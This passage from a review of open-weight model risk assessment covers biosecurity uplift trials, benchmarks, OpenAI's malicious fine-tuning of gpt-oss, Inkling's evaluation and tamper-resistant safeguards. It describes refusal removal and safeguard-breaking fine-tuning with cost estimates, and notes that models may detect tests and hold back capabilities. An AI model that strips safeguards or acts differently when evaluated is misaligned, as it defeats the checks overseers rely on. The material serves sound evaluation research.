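Amazon tested newer models, but had participants write plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared people who planned with a model from the start, people who planned without one, and people who planned without one and then used a model to revise their work. For the biological scenarios, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written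 them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift for radiological weapons, but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. They set their criteria for "material" before seeing the scores, which makes the finding easier to trust.

Active Site's participants used only closed models, and the MIT hackathon used an open-weight model but had no control group. A developer planning to publish weights therefore has to run its own trial or guess from results for closed models how much its own would help a novice.

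Most of these trials recruit novices, who may not be the people to worry about most. Righetti estimated that most of the additional people able to make a dangerous virus were science and engineering graduates. A trained person can spot a wrong answer and knows what to ask next. If a model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, a novice who starts at 5% gains two percentage points, while a trained person who starts at 40% gains sixteen. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, people with PhDs in biology scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of trained people.

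Every laboratory trial uses harmless stand-ins. Active Site's participants worked with a virus that does not cause disease, did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. These conditions made the work easier than a real attempt. Other conditions made it harder, since a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help. It is therefore unclear whether the trial was easier or harder than a real attempt overall.

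Even with a clear laboratory result, estimating the risk of harm relies entirely on judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

### What question tests predict

Most developers rely on question-and-answer tests, which cost far less and are much faster to run than any trial. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers four such tests of 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam and Kimi K3, from its Chinese rival Moonshot. Each model took every test three times. Three of the tests require a model to pick out every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. The fourth, World-Class Biology, requires written answers, which other AI models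 grade.

| Test | Subject | Expert reference score | Best open-weight model | Beam (rank of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 48.5% (8th) |
| World-Class Biology | Interpreting research findings | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 37.9% (8th) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 52% (joint 3rd) |
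| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 31% | Beam, 61% | 61% (1st) |

The strongest model varies by test. Beam ranks in the lower half of the 13 models on general biology but first on dangerous pathogens, so a developer that reported only a general test would miss the result that matters most for misuse. All 13 models beat the expert reference on the first and last tests.

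These scores are for models working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, with or without AI models. On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7% and those with only the internet scored 5.1%. On the pathogen test, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. The main result is that models made novices "4.16 times more accurate", but this is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is still a very large effect.

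According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But in Active Site's laboratory study, participants with o3 were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Part of the reason for the gap between test and laboratory results is that specialists write the test questions in specialist language, whereas a novice at a bench has to work out what has gone wrong before asking about it.

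Question tests still have some use. A model that fails them badly is unlikely to teach anyone virology, so a low score is some reassurance, provided the tester tried hard to get good answers out of the model. But open-weight models now routinely outscore experts, so few capable ones will score low, and a high score shows only that the model has the knowledge.

More realistic questions may make benchmarks a better guide to whether a model helps a novice. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, and so may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary work. The new tasks are closer to what a struggling novice would need help with, but no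 novices take part in the test.

Researchers do not know how well any test score predicts success in the laboratory, because one large laboratory trial with one generation of models gives only one point of comparison. To find out, they would need to repeat the trial with several models whose scores differ widely. Open-weight models would suit this well, since researchers could run exactly the same version years later.

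## Fine-tuning a model for harm before releasing it

A test score also depends on which version of the model is tested. Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google and Meta, estimated possible harm mainly by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Those rates don't measure what the model could do after a determined attacker removed the refusals and trained it further in biology or hacking. Before releasing gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, OpenAI made and tested such a version itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI used to make the model as capable as possible at harmful tasks. Thinking Machines used a simpler version of the method on Inkling in July 2026.

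### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models OpenAI released, which has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end chip. They imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, strong training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker cannot build a comparable model from scratch but can train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a program adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well.

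OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for harm in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI research because the model was far from High in that area and had already been trained extensively on related tasks.

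A skilled team could alter the model and post its version for anyone to download, including novices. OpenAI's method covers that case as long as the team has no more resources than the researchers assumed. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before release, notes that OpenAI ruled out of scope the case in which a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights.

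### Training and testing for biology

The researchers first made a helpful-only variant by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Its score on a graduate-level science test stayed about the same. They then used public and in-house sets of biology questions to train it to search the web while it reasoned. The model trailed experts most at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they also built a dataset for that skill. They had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

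The researchers measured the result with four in-house tests. They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the other open models |
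| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on obscure practical knowledge | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the other open models |

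The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge means little. The study tested a near-final version of the model, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the final version, reports a higher score for o3 on that test too.

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation whose question tests Reflection AI later used. On average across four of those tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. These results are less reassuring than the in-house ones. SecureBio's other work included longer tasks and manual attempts to draw out dangerous help, and it rated the model below o3 in overall reliability and depth. Overall, the fine-tuned model seems slightly weaker than o3 in biology.

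Much of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored about zero because it refused every question, while the altered model scored higher than the experts. A developer that tested only the released model would have reported a score of about zero.

### Training and testing for cyberattacks

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a computer with standard hacking tools and a web browser, and the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five simulated networks in which an attacker has to carry out several linked steps.

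The training hardly helped. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's, by three percentage points according to OpenAI's model card. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline but expected a security professional to complete them all.

They give several reasons. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser helped little because the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts and found helpful information in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood the limits of its tools and gave up on promising approaches.

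An attacker can also keep trying until something works. To estimate how far this would get them, the researchers fitted a formula to the model's results:

Chance of success within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one try, and α reflects how independent the tries are. If α is 1, the tries are fully independent, and a model that succeeds 20% of the time would have more than a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in seven tries. If α is smaller, the model tends to fail the same challenge repeatedly, and retries help less. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching public code for flaws on its own machines, but might deter someone trying to stay hidden in a live network.

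### From test scores to a release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do. They write that the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

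The comparison with other open models was cautious because it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what an attacker could already do. The researchers got past the other models' refusals but did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools.

The claim that the model stays below High is harder to support. A score measures what one team got out of the model in the time it had, so apart from random error, it is a lower bound on what the weights can do. To conclude that no attacker could reach a threshold, OpenAI must also assume that the capability it failed to find is smaller than the gap between its score and the threshold. That gap was large in cybersecurity, since the model could not complete even the easier simulated attacks. It was much smaller in biology, because fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3, which METR describes as close to High.

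Some evidence suggests that the researchers did not miss much harmful capability. Few attackers have training software as good as OpenAI's. In biology, having many copies of the model vote on each answer did not raise scores. In cybersecurity, the researchers tried training on another model's successful attempts and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points.

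But a flat result can mean either that the model has reached its limit or that the tester has not found the right method. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They did not retrain the model on the dangerous texts OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Their tools were simple, and they cite studies in which using software to divide a job among several copies of a model improved performance. This approach might well help with the poor use of time and abandoned attempts that held gpt-oss back.

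Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. Rewarding a model for high scores on harmful tasks should reduce this problem, since holding back would earn it less reward, but this is not guaranteed to work. Testers could check the method by applying it to a model with a hidden ability they already know about and seeing whether the fine-tuning reveals it.

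### A threshold outsiders could not see

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw an early draft, details of the training data and results from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. They made 22 recommendations. By OpenAI's count, it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent.

Some of the changes were substantial, and they made the published study clearly stronger than the draft. OpenAI added the training data on faulty laboratory procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, replaced an outdated virology test and ran some of the extra cybersecurity experiments. It also fixed problems in ProtocolQA that had inflated models' scores, and retested all the models.

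OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. The first was to use stronger supporting software in all the tests, which the company expected to add little. The second was to change how open models are compared with closed ones that refuse. The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept ProtocolQA, arguing that it provided a signal the other tests did not.

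ProtocolQA was important because, according to METR, it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. The model later fell short on the new TroubleshootingBench as well. If ProtocolQA's 108 questions are a random sample of the problems that come up in a laboratory, a score near the experts' 54% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, which is wide for a test on which a release might depend.

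METR's main unresolved concern was the threshold for calling a model High. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria and a justification. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR therefore counts this recommendation as only partly addressed, which seems to be why it credits OpenAI with eight of METR's 17 recommendations, while the company claimed nine.

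Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most in-house tests, but they can't check how far o3 was below the High threshold. OpenAI had treated another of its models, ChatGPT agent, as High in July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. The threshold apparently lies between o3 and ChatGPT agent, a range that OpenAI's models crossed within months.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the review. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, and says its conclusions did not change. These limits are understandable for a company about to launch a product, but they mean that the reviewers helped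 OpenAI measure the model better without endorsing its decision to release it.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15, 2026, and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on July 30. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training.

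Thinking Machines divided its internal tests into three groups. The first tested the models' knowledge of cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second used direct requests for harmful content, and tasks in which a model operates software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company found both models comparable to other open-weight models in all three groups.

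It also gave early access to four outside organisations. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for deception, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. The company reported that none of them found capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed, or meaningfully weaker safeguards.

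Thinking Machines used its helpful-only variants to estimate the worst case, but it does not describe training them further to improve at biology or hacking. Its study is therefore closer to the first stage of OpenAI's, and a weaker test of what a well-funded attacker could achieve. OpenAI's results suggest that the missing training may matter little for hacking, where it barely helped, but could matter more for biology.

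| | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Inkling (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Trained the model for harmful skills | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity | None described |
| Outside involvement | Three reviewers of the method, one of which also tested the model | Four organisations that tested the model |
| Absolute threshold | Below High, by unpublished criteria | None stated |
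| Comparison with open models | Small addition in biology | No material addition |
| Dangerous-capability results | Charts and partial figures | Words only |

The biggest weakness of the Inkling assessment is that it gives only conclusions, without numbers, for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) does give detailed scores for coding, mathematics and vision. Its safety scores measure how the released model responds to harmful requests and to harmless ones that resemble them. Inkling scored 78.0% on FORTRESS, a test of adversarial requests, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for the closed Claude Fable 5. Fine-tuning can make such results irrelevant. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) also omits numbers for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control.

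A reader therefore cannot tell which models the company compared with its helpful-only variants, how large the differences were or how much random error the tests had. "Comparable" could mean two points better or ten points worse. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, wrote that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. There may be reasons to withhold some details of weapons tests, but OpenAI published charts of its gpt-oss scores without the dangerous specifics.

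The company's conclusion is still plausible. On general tests of reasoning and coding, Inkling was mostly behind the best open models of the time, such as GLM-5.2. A model that trails on most other tasks is less likely to lead on weapons-related ones, but Reflection AI's Beam was an exception, ranking first on dangerous pathogens despite being mediocre in general biology.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that a model no more capable than existing ones can still add risk by making dangerous abilities easier to use. It says it considered this and found that neither Inkling nor Inkling-Small meaningfully broadens access, because models of similar or greater strength were already available. That argument works only if the existing models are as easy to run. The most compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of chip memory, while Inkling-Small needs 180 and does slightly better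 on several coding tests. If no other small model had been as good, Inkling-Small could have widened access a lot without being the strongest model on any test. But it had a close rival, at least in general ability: DeepSeek V4 Flash is about the same size and has the same overall score on one independent index.

### Two rules for releasing a model

OpenAI applied two rules to gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines relied on one of them for Inkling. Let C be the capability of the new model after malicious fine-tuning, T a level considered too dangerous to release, B the capability of the best model people can already download, and d the largest increase a developer will accept.

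Absolute rule: release if C < T

Relative rule: release if C − B ≤ d

Under the absolute rule, a developer can release a model far more capable than any available one if it stays below T, but must hold back a model above T even if an equally capable one is already public. The relative rule would block the first release and allow the second. The relative rule is easier to apply, because comparing two models on the same test is simpler than deciding what score would make a model too dangerous. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* also notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk.

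The relative rule causes trouble when it is applied repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 70 points on a test, the best open model scores 50, and d is 3 points.

| Release | Best open model before | New model | Increase over the best | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| 3rd | 56 | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| 5th | 62 | 65 | 3 | 15 |
| 7th | 68 | 71 | 3 | 21 |

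Every developer follows the rule, yet the seventh release crosses the danger level. With a release every two months, this takes a year. The absolute rule would have stopped the seventh model, and so would a relative rule that compared every new model with the one available at the start.

This can happen even when developers are careful. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several points wide on some of their tests, so an honest tester could find no significant difference seven times in a row. Real-world uplift is even harder to detect. If each release multiplied a novice's chance of success by 1.15, twenty releases would raise it from 1% to 16%. A laboratory trial would need far more participants than anyone has recruited to detect just one of those increases.

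The baseline for real releases has moved quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9% without tools in August 2025. Eleven months later, Inkling scored 29.7% on the text questions, and GLM-5.2 had 40.1%. Inkling would have been a large advance over gpt-oss-120b, but it was unremarkable among its contemporaries. The exam measures academic knowledge and reasoning rather than danger, but the scores show how much a comparison can change within a year.

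The baseline for judging gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was testing it. SecureBio compared the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model available to SecureBio, and found gpt-oss generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI's further tests showed that they were competitive with gpt-oss in biology. These releases helped make gpt-oss a small addition to what open models could already do, even though gpt-oss itself had not become safer.

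Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open models to dangerous levels without any clear jump. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the last a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns that shifting baselines can let total risk rise undetected. Zhang, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, raises the more basic difficulty that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

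*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if developers count the models they expect from rivals as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. GovAI found that some companies' safety policies already let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Those policies mostly concern closed models, whose developers can restore the safeguards later, but a developer that publishes weights for the same reason cannot restore them.

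### The case for the relative rule

The best reply is that if an attacker can already download a model that is just as capable and just as easy to use, keeping a new one closed prevents almost no harm and denies its benefits to researchers and defenders. Once a single rival had broken an absolute rule, the rule would penalise every developer who still followed it. On this view, the total danger is a real problem, but it is for governments and the industry as a whole to address, because no single company can solve it by withholding such a model.

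Gradual progress, with slightly stronger models every few months, may also give defenders time to adjust that they would not have if the same improvement came all at once. Thinking Machines makes a similar argument for widening access in stages, as long as defences improve as fast as the models.

The reply works for a developer whose model is behind the best available, but not for one whose model is ahead. In the invented example, all seven models were better than anything available when they came out. If any one of those developers had waited, the baseline would have stayed lower until another developer raised it. Even gpt-oss, which OpenAI described as a small addition, was clearly the best open model on TroubleshootingBench. The effect of one developer holding back depends on how soon a rival would release a similar model, which a comparison made on release day doesn't measure.

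Developers could keep the advantages of the relative rule and still notice the build-up by comparing each release with both the best model available at the time, to show what the release adds, and a fixed point in the past. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* draws a similar distinction between a world with only, for example, 2023-level technology and one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Developers should also report the increase in absolute terms, such as expected deaths a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

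A fixed comparison would show when the total had grown too large, but somebody would still have to decide where to stop. Thinking Machines expects to change its approach as its models get closer to the frontier, and it plans to publish conditions for stopping a release. Axios reported that the company was already training more powerful successors when Inkling came out.

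## Testing whether safeguards survive tampering

OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss with further training, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try the same. Releasing a capable model would be much safer if developers could build in a safeguard that further training did not remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of such safeguards, often reporting encouraging results from their own tests. One of the best known is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presented it as evidence that progress on the problem was possible. Four months later, another team reran the attacks and got very different results.

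### Training against simulated attackers

The main version of TAR is designed to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained the model so that hazardous text produced scrambled internal activity. Fine-tuning easily undoes this kind of safeguard if nothing else protects it, so they added a second stage of training with two levels.

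At the inner level, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model to bring the hazardous knowledge back. At the outer level, the defender checks how much the attacked copy has recovered, then adjusts the original model so that the same kind of attack will work less well next time. The defender repeats this 750 times with varying attacks. In simplified form, it looks for the weights θ that minimise:

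λ₁ × average of L_tamper(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the weights after an attack, and the average is over the simulated attacks. L_tamper is low if the attacked model is still useless on hazardous topics. L_retain is low if the original model still works normally on everything else, and the two λs set how much each goal counts. Without the second term, the defender could get a low loss by replacing the weights with random numbers.

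How well a safeguard survives tampering depends heavily on how the defender defines L_tamper. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They got better results by rewarding the attacked model for spreading its predictions widely over possible next words.

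The test for hazardous knowledge was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to the hazardous material. Random guessing scores 25% on average. The biology results below are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks. Most of the attacks ran for 500 steps, where a step is one update of the model's weights.

| Model | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack | General knowledge before attack |
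|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| LLMU, an earlier method | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR kept scores near chance in chemistry and cybersecurity too. But it lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which is a lot for a developer trying to release a competitive product. A separate version of TAR, meant to protect refusals, was much less effective. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

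These figures come from a later version of the paper, which claims resistance to "hundreds of steps". An earlier version claimed as many as 5,000 steps, against 28 attacks.

### The same attacks, run again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise. They used the inventors' published models, code and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled differently in each of five runs.

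Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks on TAR failed completely and that the third recovered about 45% accuracy. In the new runs, each of the three attacks pushed accuracy above 60% at least once, close to the level of the undefended model. RepNoise failed in the same way under two of the attack settings.

The original figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were accurate reports of particular attempts. But an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

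Qi and colleagues also made attacks more reliable by using standard training software or slightly different settings. They recovered some of the first public TAR model's knowledge without any further training. Its score rose from about 25% to over 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

The TAR team independently released a second version after finding biology material in the data it had used to preserve harmless abilities. This version passed the chat-format test but often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Qi and colleagues found other side effects that the original multiple-choice tests had missed.

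| Test | Without TAR | With TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Compliance with general harmful requests | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The results in the last row suggest that training the model to suppress weapons knowledge weakened its existing refusals of other requests.

Qi and colleagues also doubt that TAR removed the knowledge. Further training on material without the hazardous content restored much of the model's WMDP score, which should not happen if the knowledge is gone. They suspect that TAR works largely by making the start of further training unstable. That can stop a careless attacker, but it is a much weaker safeguard than removing the knowledge would be.

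### How to state a durability claim

Averages made TAR look stronger than it was. Of the 28 attacks in the earlier version of the paper, 20 applied the same basic method to the same data with different settings. Fine-tuning a small add-on instead of the whole model, which takes less compute, largely broke the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported this themselves, but only two of the 28 attacks used that method. As an invented example, suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 28% and two raise it to 65%. The average is under 31%, but an attacker needs only one of the two that work.

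Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. A buyer can see what the rating covers and that a burglar with more time may get in.

They propose three rules for AI safeguards. First, researchers should state which modifications a safeguard is supposed to withstand. Second, they should attack it with methods designed for that defence, which requires understanding how it works. Third, they should repeat the attacks with different random choices and measure safety and usefulness in several ways. A claim for TAR that followed these rules would sound less impressive than the original, but a developer could rely on it. It would include the kinds of fine-tuning covered, the maximum number of steps, and the worst result from repeated runs alongside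 the loss of ordinary ability.

The re-test covered only two defences, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may still make attacks harder. The original claim persists in policy writing. Özcan and colleagues, writing after the re-test, still cite TAR as a promising approach, though they describe the field as early-stage.

### What ten thousand steps cost

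Even with a reliable count of steps, a developer cannot tell how hard a safeguard is to remove. Researchers measure that difficulty in several units, and each misses part of it.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Updates to the weights | How much material each update uses |
| Examples or tokens (word fragments) | Training material | How hard the material is to obtain |
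| Computing | Arithmetic operations | Failed attempts, unless the tester adds them |
| Money | The price of computing and data | Future price falls, and sharing of the altered model |
| Expertise | Skill and working time | Help from AI agents |

Tampering resistance is most commonly measured in training steps. According to Casper and colleagues, papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best safeguards last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The two figures are hard to compare because one step can use dozens of examples. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

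A rough calculation supports this. One of the most durable results so far comes from a model with about 7 billion parameters, whose developers filtered dangerous material out of its training data. It withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 7 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

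Suppose a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. The whole run would take just under nine hours and cost about $26. Split perfectly across 64 chips, it would take about eight minutes and cost the same. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at about $200, still far less than the computing budget of millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss.

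Besides computing power, an attacker needs suitable data and the expertise to get the training to work. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be. The Forum post argues that expertise is becoming a weaker barrier as AI agents get better at engineering. If one person overcomes these obstacles and shares the resulting model, others don't have to. Casper and colleagues say thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already in circulation.

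A safeguard also gets cheaper to break as computing improves. The Forum post estimates that the cost of a given amount of training falls by a factor of 1.4 a year from better hardware alone, or 4.2 from better hardware and algorithms together. For a safeguard to cost more than $10,000 to remove in three years, it would have to cost about $27,000 to remove today at the slower rate, or $740,000 at the faster one. The faster rate is much less certain, because algorithms improve in jumps.

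Tamper resistance also has a ceiling, because once removing a safeguard costs more than training a comparable model from scratch, an attacker can train one instead. The ceiling is higher for large models because they are expensive to train. Each step of fine-tuning also costs more on a large model, but large models tend to learn from fewer examples, so an attacker may need fewer steps. The Forum post found no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size.

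### Tampering as a stricter test than prompting

Tampering tests can also help developers who never publish their weights. Testers usually look for dangerous behaviour by trying different prompts, but they can't try them all, because there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* whether tampering gives a better estimate of the worst case, much as engineers test structures under heavier loads than they expect in use.

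In one study, researchers used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested 65 resulting models, including a public TAR model. They tried five prompting attacks and six kinds of tampering on each. The better of two types of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompting attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied additional prompting attacks, which most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 of the 65.

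A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what users might later extract with prompts. The estimate isn't guaranteed to hold, because prompting did better than fine-tuning on a few models, and every model in the experiment came from the same 8-billion-parameter original.

Most of the suppression methods were very fragile. For every method that preserved the model's general usefulness, fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points on WMDP within 16 steps. A single step recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

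TAR was the exception, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its score by more than 10 points. That does not contradict Qi and colleagues, whose attacks on TAR ran for many more steps. But Che and colleagues gave TAR a very low overall rating because it did so much damage to the model. They scored each method before any attack:

Score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ largest possible fall in WMDP accuracy

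A perfect method scores 1, and an unchanged model scores 0. TAR cut WMDP accuracy by 42 points out of a possible 45 but also lowered general ability by 38 points, so its score was (42 − 38) ÷ 45, or 0.09. The best method scored 0.96, but fine-tuning then restored most of the knowledge the method had suppressed. None of the eight methods was both useful and durable.

### Larger models have more to hide

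Most released models have only ordinary refusals, which are easier to remove than TAR. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous capability these refusals conceal in models of different sizes. They estimated effective dangerous capability by multiplying a model's WMDP accuracy by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the difference between the stripped model and the released one:

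Safety gap = (accuracy × compliance when stripped) − (accuracy × compliance as released)

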